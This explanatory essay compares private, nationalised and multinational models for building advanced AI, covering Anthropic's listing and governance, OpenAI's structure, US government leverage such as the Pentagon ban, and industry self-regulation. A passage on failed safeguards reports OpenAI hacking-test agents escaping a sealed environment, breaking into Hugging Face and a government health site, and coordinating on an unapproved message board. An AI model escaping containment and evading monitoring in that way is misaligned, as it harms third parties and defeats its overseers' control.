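# Who should build advanced AI: private companies, national governments or international institutions

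## The three models and the four questions they are compared on

Private companies build today's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide what to train, how to fund it and, within the law, when to release it. Governments have handled some earlier technologies differently. The United States government built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme. European states jointly fund CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and a wider group that includes the United States, Russia and China is building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Intelsat, which a group of governments set up in 1964, ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

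These precedents suggest three models for who should build advanced AI. Under the private model, companies own the project and decide what to build, within the law. Under the nationalised model, one government owns the project or directs its main decisions. Under the multinational model, several governments fund the project and govern it jointly under an agreement.

Who should build advanced AI is a live political question in late 2026, and some of the people pressing it run AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer in September that he had always found it "very strange" for a private company to be building this technology, and that he could imagine some kind of joint governance by elected governments (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI described three possible endgames for AI to his staff, including one in which a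 single firm dominates all the others (The Information, *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants to move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*). Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the government to take over the companies altogether. Adam Thierer responds to ideas like these in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central political control, always with the same argument.

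### Models, chips and weights

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people do. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the research organisation Forethought that compares several ways of organising the work, sets a higher bar. It counts a system as AGI only if it can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. A system that matched the best engineers but cost ten times their salary would not qualify. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

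Training such models takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Compute is the most expensive part of the business. Forethought estimates that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Because chips are physical goods that must be made and shipped, governments can also withhold them. They can do this through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, models or know-how to other countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites American, Japanese and Dutch controls that keep certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

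Such a barrier may not last long. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in four years. The most advanced models also improve during that time, so a country behind the barrier may be able to afford an older model but still lack the latest capabilities.

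Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the research or the training run, and can try to remove the developer's safety restrictions. A rival state that steals the weights also erases much of the lead that the original project paid for. Security is therefore part of the argument over ownership. Forethought thinks that government involvement could protect weights better than companies do on their own, but that a project involving several countries may be harder to secure than a purely American one because more actors take part.

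The last term is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Each better system would do better research, and progress may be faster than human researchers could achieve. Forethought mentions a gain in algorithmic efficiency of five orders of magnitude within a year, which would mean the same performance for a hundred-thousandth of the compute. Nobody has observed anything like that, and whether it is possible remains disputed. But the warnings no longer come only from outsiders. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities. If he is right, a lead of a few months could become enormous, and it would matter a great deal who was in charge when the process began.

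### Owning, directing, benefiting

Each model specifies who owns the project, who can stop or direct it, and who receives what it produces. In the textbook version of each model, the same party fills all three roles.

| Model | Who owns it | Who can stop or direct it | Who receives what it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Shareholders | The company's managers and board, within the law | Shareholders and paying customers |
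| Nationalised | Usually one government | That government | The state, and its public if the state so chooses |
| Multinational | Member governments together | Members, under the voting rules of their agreement | Members, and any outsiders for whom the agreement provides |

In practice, the answers differ from one question to another. In an invented example, shareholders own a laboratory called Larkfield, its managers set the research programme, and customers pay to use its models. Parliament then passes a law requiring Larkfield to get a ministry's consent before each release. Ownership and the distribution of profits stay the same, but the ministry can now keep a finished model off the market for as long as it likes.

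Larkfield is still mostly private, because the ministry can stop a release but cannot make the laboratory build anything. Suppose the ministry agreed to a release only if Larkfield first trained a model for the army. The government would then be directing a main decision, and the laboratory would work like a nationalised one no matter who owned its shares. This middle ground is usually called soft nationalisation, which means government control of a company through contracts, orders, licences or partial stakes, without full ownership.

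Income from AI can also be separated from control over it. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI*, which argues for public control modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the US government-owned power producer, describes two current proposals. One would have the public hold non-voting shares in AI companies, which bring in income but give no say in how the companies are run. The other would give governments golden shares, which carry a veto when public safety is at risk but need not bring in significant income. Politicians could call either proposal public ownership of AI, though the two have almost nothing in common.

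Multinational projects can be just as mixed. In the plan Forethought sketches, governments and companies may both buy equity, but only countries vote. Private companies do the development work under contract, and a tenth of the equity is set aside for countries that stay outside the project but agree to stop training frontier models. Ownership, votes, development work and proceeds each follow a different rule, so readers can learn little about such a project from the label "international".

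### Building and inspecting

Many people who call for an international AI body have in mind one that would regulate AI rather than build it. Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons but does not run their power stations. An "IAEA for AI" would inspect data centres, demand audits and perhaps restrict some releases, while companies continued to own and train the models.

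Ho and colleagues separate developing advanced AI from regulating it. Of the eight international functions they list, they group developing frontier AI with research and the spread of technology, and they group setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips with rulemaking and enforcement. *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI's literature review of 49 proposals for new bodies, makes much the same division. Its main example of enforcement is the IAEA, and its examples of joint research are CERN and ITER.

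The two kinds of body need different things. A builder needs capital, engineers and compute, and somebody has to decide what it makes. An inspectorate needs a treaty and the right to enter buildings, and on the IAEA's record it can take a very long time to acquire real powers. The literature review gives the dates: states founded the agency in 1957, it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, it took a leading part in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons only with the treaty of 1968, and the Additional Protocol strengthened its powers of verification in 1997. That is forty years. Critics in the review doubt that AI will wait so long, which is one reason why some people turn from inspecting to building. (Whether builders move any faster is something the record can show.)

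The distinction between builders and inspectorates is less clear when a builder wants a monopoly. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, would have given one authority a monopoly over nuclear activities, and under Forethought's plan, member states would ban frontier training outside the joint project. Such a ban does little unless someone checks that nobody else is training, so a monopoly builder also needs inspectors, its own or somebody else's, while an inspectorate does not need to build AI.

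Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a legitimate democratic process for a technology this transformative would start with whether to build it at all. This objection applies to all three models, because each presupposes that the technology will be built, though they differ in who could still decide against it.

### Four questions

How fast does the model move? The simplest measure is the time from the decision to start until the first working result: a tested bomb, a satellite that carries calls, an AI model that people can use. Such comparisons are rough, since a fusion reactor is harder to build than a satellite, so it also helps to compare each project with its own promised date. The other measure is how much capital the model can raise. If Forethought's trillion-dollar estimate is roughly right, a model that cannot raise money on that scale is ruled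 out, however well it governs itself. Forethought acknowledges that governments may find it politically difficult to spend that much on a single project.

A fast project isn't necessarily a good one, since many critics care most about whether it can slow down. Forethought wants its project to be larger and further ahead than any competitor so that it can pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion, and would accept an earlier AGI in exchange for that control.

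Government control raises two questions. The first is who can block a decision, and at what stage: when the project asks for money, when training starts, or when a finished model is about to be released. The second, which people tend to overlook, is what checks bind the government once it has that power. Amodei worried in the CBS News interview that a single government could abuse the technology just as easily as a single company could. Courts, legislatures and rival agencies can restrain a national project, and the other members can restrain a multinational one if the voting rules let them. Forethought would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would require a two-thirds majority plus the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. How much the other members could restrain the United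 States therefore depends almost entirely on which decisions count as major.

Global inclusion depends on which countries hold votes, which hold shares and which only have access. A country benefits if its hospitals can use a model cheaply, but its government may have no say in what the next model is for. The number of member countries can also mislead. The literature review cites researchers who see a "paradox of participation" in AI governance, where poorer countries get a seat but lack the resources to use it. The review also notes that very broad bodies may be slow to agree, and may then agree only on the lowest common denominator. Forethought proposes nine rich countries as founding members. It admits that this is unjust to most of the world's population, but accepts it because a wider group may not be feasible.

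The last question is about race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers or states to move faster or take more risk because others might build advanced AI first. The relevant evidence is whether rivals speed up, cut back on safety work or join once a project exists. This is the hardest of the four questions to answer, because nobody can observe what the rivals would have done without the project. Some of the pressure is still visible. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already citing national competitiveness.

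A big lead might slow a race or intensify it. Stafford and Trager, whose work the literature review summarises, describe a "Hopeless Laggard effect". When one side is clearly ahead, both can gain from a bargain in which the leader shares the technology and the laggard stops racing. The bargain depends on the laggard believing that it can't catch up, so two states that are nearly level have much less reason to accept it.

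It also matters who is racing. Forethought expects an international project to reduce racing compared with private development, since it would probably hold a monopoly. But it sees a drawback compared with a global project under the United Nations, which is that China would be less likely to take part, and this could lead to racing or conflict. A government that merges its country's AI companies into one project ends the race between them, but may well start a faster one with its closest rival country.

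## Private companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. This was the largest stock-market listing on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Six chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. In December 2025, Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) had valued the company at $300 billion, based on a funding round then under way. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, valued it at around $2 trillion after the first trades.

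### Where the speed comes from

Anthropic could raise money without a legislature's vote and without waiting for its public listing, which took most of a year to prepare. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO* reports that the company raised $65 billion from private investors before it filed its first papers in June. By the end of that month, it had raised $141.1 billion in all.

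Investors are paying for growth. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.24 billion. Most customers pay by usage, so a better model soon brings in money for the next one. The company roughly breaks even on its operations, with a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Its reported net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but this is mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into its shares, and when the company's value rose, it had to book the notes' rise in value as a loss.

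Most of the money will go on compute. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is close to Forethought's trillion-dollar estimate for the largest training run at the end of the decade, although Anthropic's figure covers several years and includes the computing that serves customers. Anthropic does not have this money yet. According to figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, it held $131.8 billion at the end of September and expected about $79 billion from the public offering. The private sale brings the total to roughly $237 billion, about a quarter of its commitments. Customers, lenders or new shareholders will have to provide the rest. Private companies can therefore raise enough capital, but only while outsiders keep expecting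 growth.

These figures are more reliable than most in the industry because they come from Anthropic's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Auditors check the annual accounts in such filings but normally not the interim figures, and all the figures for 2026 are interim. OpenAI filed for a listing confidentially in June, so outsiders have much less information about its finances. It said in March that a funding round had valued it at $852 billion. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) repeats a leaked, unaudited forecast from OpenAI's internal documents, reported by The Information, of a $14 billion loss in 2026 and total losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. According to the same article, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

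Companies can also hire fast because they can pay people in shares, which a government laboratory on civil-service pay cannot do. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and all but the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading.

Several companies are also developing advanced AI at once, with different products and different bets on research. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-5 set the record on that index in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra set a new one in September 2026. Users don't always agree with the benchmarks, and the lead can change within weeks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, thezvi describes a poor third quarter for Anthropic, when people disliked three Claude models in a row and Astra impressed them. By late October, thezvi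 thought Anthropic's new Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next release.

This is an advantage over a single project. Anthropic's bad summer slowed its growth somewhat, but customers could buy from OpenAI and the field kept advancing. If one national laboratory had trained those three models, customers would have had no alternative. The drawback is that every company is under pressure to stay ahead of the others. According to thezvi, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Competition is thus pushing the companies towards the kind of process that could set off an intelligence explosion. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns that AI-assisted research could make its models advance faster than its safety measures, as Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*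 notes.

### Who can stop what

Both leading companies have unusual constitutions, which their founders designed so that profit would not have the last word.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, its business has been run by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent of the shares after the reorganisation, slightly fewer than Microsoft. But it appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can hold back the release of a model. On paper, these powers are among the strongest checks on any private company.

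The board of OpenAI's non-profit has used its strongest power once, under the older structure, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it lost because the engineers could leave and an investor was ready to hire them, and both conditions still hold.

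Control of Anthropic rests on two shares that pay no dividend and give no claim on the company's wealth. The seven co-founders hold one, the Class F share, through a company of their own. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, holds the other, the Class T share, which elects and removes four of the seven directors. The founders' votes decide the other three. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but their class of stock generally has no vote.

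The trust cannot cancel a training run, and as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, it cannot dismiss the chief executive either. It can replace four directors, and the new directors could then do both. This would be slow in an emergency, but it would work if the trust were willing to act and nobody could undo its decision. Both conditions are doubtful. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. Thezvi also thinks the trust looks like a sound body for ordinary corporate governance, but that does not mean it would act on AI safety.

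Much of the detail was also hard to check from outside. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, noted in October that the agreement governing the trust was not public. The company's charter did reveal one weak point. One of the trust's four board seats was empty at the time, which left the trust without a majority. The board could split three against three, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

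Public benefit status lets directors delay or drop a product without having to show that this was best for the share price, but it doesn't force careless directors to do so. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders can sue to make directors balance profit against the company's public purpose, so someone harmed by a model could not sue on these grounds.

Listing on a stock exchange usually gives shareholders more power, but Anthropic has arranged its listing so that this mostly does not happen. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, one of those rules would have required an independent committee to choose new directors, and Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Once most of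 the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any hostile takeover.

The listing does change the pressure on people inside Anthropic. The company now has to publish results every quarter, and its employees can check the value of their savings every day. The founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year. If Anthropic announced a long pause in training, everyone who has to approve it would see the cost in the share price that afternoon. The prospectus also gave outsiders their first official account of what Anthropic owed and how voting power was divided.

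### Whether rivals can hold back

In 2026 Anthropic has repeatedly revised its promises about pausing development. The version of its safety policy that took effect in February dropped a pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and the company would no longer pause alone if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the whole industry to slow down. Moran quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk. The prospectus followed in October, and thezvi concluded from it that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said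 it "will not bend to either business or political pressure".

The prospectus is a better guide to what Anthropic would do than the last promise, even though the promise sounds unconditional. Investors can sue over what is in a prospectus, so lawyers check it line by line, whereas a founder's message is hard to enforce. Amodei may mean every word, and the board may back him, but Anthropic would still be free to choose otherwise.

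The company has enough money to pause, at least at first. About $70 billion of its $895 billion in commitments falls due within twelve months, and it has more than three times that in hand. Losing customers would be a bigger problem. Five of them account for about a quarter of its revenue, and they could move to a rival with a newer model. Altman reportedly expressed the same worry more bluntly in October, when he told his staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. The remark comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, but it is consistent with his public statements that he wants common rules for everyone.

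Company safeguards have also failed, most seriously at OpenAI. In July it was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, in an environment meant to be sealed. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that the agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the company before Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

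In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September another agent escaped from a training environment, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, at what it calls "a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests.

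These decisions are evidence against the idea that a company in a race can never stop. OpenAI gave up a release when its closest rival arguably had the best model on the market. GPT-6.1 is the strongest example because OpenAI acted on its own tests, before the public had the model. But both training pauses came after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them. By late October commentators were already waiting for version 6.2. One company has stopped for weeks after a scare, but none has yet held back for anything close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, and he wants the whole industry to slow down together.

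### The companies' own regulator

One option is for rivals to bind each other to common standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. It is modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

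*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, gives the fullest account of the plan in the open press. The authority would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, decide how companies should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. Its founders disagree on whether it should run tests itself or leave them to an existing centre in the US Commerce Department, which some think has too few resources. They also have not decided who must join. Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably not be included in the first round of assessments.

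American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which a federal agency supervises, so a broker expelled from FINRA loses their livelihood. By contrast, if Anthropic or OpenAI left the new authority, it could keep selling models. Rivals who agree to hold back a product also generally face legal difficulty under competition law.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the company that makes most AI chips, object to such rules altogether. They argue that the rules would burden new developers too heavily and amount to regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape regulation to suit themselves. 李 reports that the White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the draft stalled after the two men criticised it. According to 李, officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.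 Zuckerberg and Huang now warn that the authority's founders will dominate it, but their opposition is part of the reason it lacks government backing.

Both men have a commercial interest in the matter. Meta competes with all three founders, and Nvidia benefits when many developers buy chips. But the argument does not depend on their motives, and others with less at stake make it too. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has described the companies' safety campaign as a moat to keep competitors out. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits. The same article finds that the big laboratories already had everything the accord asked for, whereas a smaller firm would have to build it from nothing.

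The objection is strongest against a rule that costs every company the same, as an audit roughly does, and weaker against one that applies only to the most capable models, since a start-up would not have to comply until it had caught up. Some of what the leading companies ask for would also hurt them. According to 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, Anthropic has sent Congress a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could halt a company's training if AI might cause more than $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to start with that proposal. But whoever defines a "frontier model" decides who has to comply, and under the present plan three of the competitors would write the definition.

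On 30 November OpenAI went further. In a blog post, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that no laboratory pass a threshold without showing that it has enough safeguards. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Those are the difficult parts, and rivals who don't trust each other cannot settle them just by publishing a proposal.

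### Customers without a vote

Most people outside the United States can buy the same models as Americans, at similar prices. Over 30 per cent of the world's 2,000 largest companies spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. The model weights stay on servers that Anthropic owns or rents, so it can end a customer's access. Since September 2025, it has refused to sell to firms with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based. The American government can also cut off customers through export controls. A foreign hospital that relies on Claude might be able to claim damages under its contract if the service stops, but neither the hospital nor its government can prevent that. Open models are the exception, because nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

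Foreigners can own part of these companies without gaining control. They can buy Anthropic's ordinary shares, but the founders will outvote them and all other shareholders. The company has also created a Public Benefit Fund to hold some of its stock, though thezvi notes that the fund's shares will be non-voting.

Foreign governments can set conditions for entering their markets. Australia announced in November that it would require frontier companies operating there to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, with significant penalties for those that did not. It acted because OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website and it considered the company's disclosure inadequate, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The plan does not yet have a start date or define which models it covers.

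Other governments have asked AI companies for promises. In November, Canada, France and four other countries signed a declaration with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. The companies agreed to some independent testing and to shut systems down when they go wrong. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also reports that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Canada and France have their own developers, Cohere and Mistral, to fall back on. A country without one could ban an American company as a last resort, but its own hospitals and firms would then lose access to that company's models.

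## The United States government's hold over its AI companies

In 2026 the United States government banned Anthropic's products from Pentagon work and imposed restrictions that took one of the company's models, Claude Fable 5, offline. It did both without owning any part of the company. The table lists the government's main means of control, from weakest to strongest.

| Means of control | Legal basis | What the government can decide | Use on an AI company |
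|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase conditions | Procurement law, including a 2018 Act on supply-chain security | The terms a supplier must accept, and whether contractors may use its products | Yes, against Anthropic since March 2026 |
| Testing before release | An executive order of June 2026, under which companies volunteer | How much officials learn about a model before the public gets it | Yes, by agreement |
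| Export controls | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Which foreigners may receive chips, software or know-how | Yes, on Nvidia's chips since 2022 and on Fable 5 in June 2026 |
| Orders under the Defense Production Act | A 1950 statute that Congress must keep renewing | Whose orders a company fills first, and perhaps which contracts it accepts | Only to demand information; officials threatened Anthropic with more |
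| Part ownership | A deal with the company, or an Act of Congress | Whatever the votes attached to the shares allow | Not on a frontier developer; on the chipmaker Intel in 2025 |
| Full takeover | An Act of Congress, with compensation | Everything the company does | Never |

The powers are ranked by the most that each would allow the government to do. Officials have been more willing to use the weaker ones, so a procurement ban has harmed Anthropic more than the Defense Production Act has.

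The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that Washington will tighten its control over AI companies in stages. Officials would first ask for more information, such as test results, incident reports and the locations of large computing clusters. They would then seek a say over risky training runs and releases, and later bring the companies into defence and intelligence work. The companies would end up privately owned but tied to the state, much like arms manufacturers. The article calls this soft nationalisation and describes it as already under way. It predicts a takeover only if the earlier steps fail or a crisis strikes.

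The government would need a new law to take over an AI company. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse after the Korean War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. At its valuation after the first day of trading, Anthropic alone would cost about $2 trillion, more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year.

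Congress can also give the government control without ownership. In 2008 it passed a law that federal officials used weeks later to take control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replace their chief executives. The companies' shares continued to trade. No similar law exists for AI, although The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" as a response to superintelligence.

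### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier company to put a model on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon originally accepted those terms. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts within 180 days, which left no room for suppliers to set their own limits.

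On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until that Friday to comply. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg Government about two threats (*US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military*, 2026). Officials might declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or they might invoke the Defense Production Act and use Claude without the company's consent. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that these threats are in tension, since it is hard to call a supplier a risk while insisting that the country's defence cannot do without it.

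The best-established power in the Defense Production Act makes companies fill defence orders before their other orders. The Pentagon would get the same Claude as everyone else, only sooner. The Act also lets the president make companies accept contracts, and lets him allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Governments used these broader powers to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, but courts have hardly tested them. Joe Biden used a milder part of the Act, which covers gathering information, to issue an order, no longer in force, that made AI companies report on their training and safety tests.

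Whether the Act would have worked against Anthropic depends on what the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that the model would stay the same and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government on this point.

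Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused would be much harder to defend. Such a demand looks like an order for a new product, and the regulations normally let a company turn down orders for things it does not supply. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining would violate its right to free speech by making the company express values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

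The administration did not need a court ruling to act against Anthropic. On 27 February Donald Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. By then the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

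Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court. The older statute defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation, finding that this definition did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is worded more loosely and covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington left the ban in force, ruling by two votes to one that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive.

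Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, whose full value of $200 million was about 0.6 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The appeals judges observed that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. The effect on contractors could be larger. It is unclear whether a defence firm may keep an accounting program that runs on Claude, for example, and National Law Review expects some firms to drop Anthropic's products altogether to be safe. It also warns that the court's reasoning extends well beyond AI, and that a software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying might count as a supply-chain risk too.

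The dispute had not ended by late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials supported it a week later. Their main complaint, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, is that Hegseth announced the decision four days before he produced the reasons for it. The administration urged the court to refuse, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

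Anthropic's rivals made the Pentagon's position much easier, because with several suppliers it did not need to compel any one of them. Other leading companies had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work before the February deadline, and xAI had accepted them for classified work as well.

### Testing, and the Fable 5 restrictions

In June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary 30-day procedure for companies to give officials early access to unreleased models for classified tests. Companies need no licence and can still release a model that officials dislike. But several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and regular consultation anyway, according to The Cairo Review, and Anthropic's experience in March gave them good reason to think so.

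The government soon showed that it could also act after a release. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, one of a line of models that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations because of their hacking skills. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, but had not given the company any specifics. Amazon's cloud business reportedly raised the alarm, even though Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest shareholders. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

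Export restrictions could take a model away from Americans as well as foreigners. An online service cannot always tell its users' location or citizenship, and American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A company that has to comply within hours may therefore find it safest to switch the model off for everybody. Export controls are also quick to impose, because the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule.

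The restriction was temporary, but The Cairo Review argues that it exposed a lasting gap. Nobody had settled who may decide that a finished model is unsafe to release, so the White House, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and Anthropic improvised. Foreign customers had no part in the decision, and some of them now have reason to prefer open Chinese models. Each time the government uses this power, American companies may therefore lose some foreign business, which would reduce the power's reach.

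### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration was much gentler in September. On the 29th, six companies signed a one-page White House accord. They promised to monitor models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, set up an internal team to check those controls, and submit to review by outside auditors and their own boards, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but for now a company that breaks it faces no penalty.

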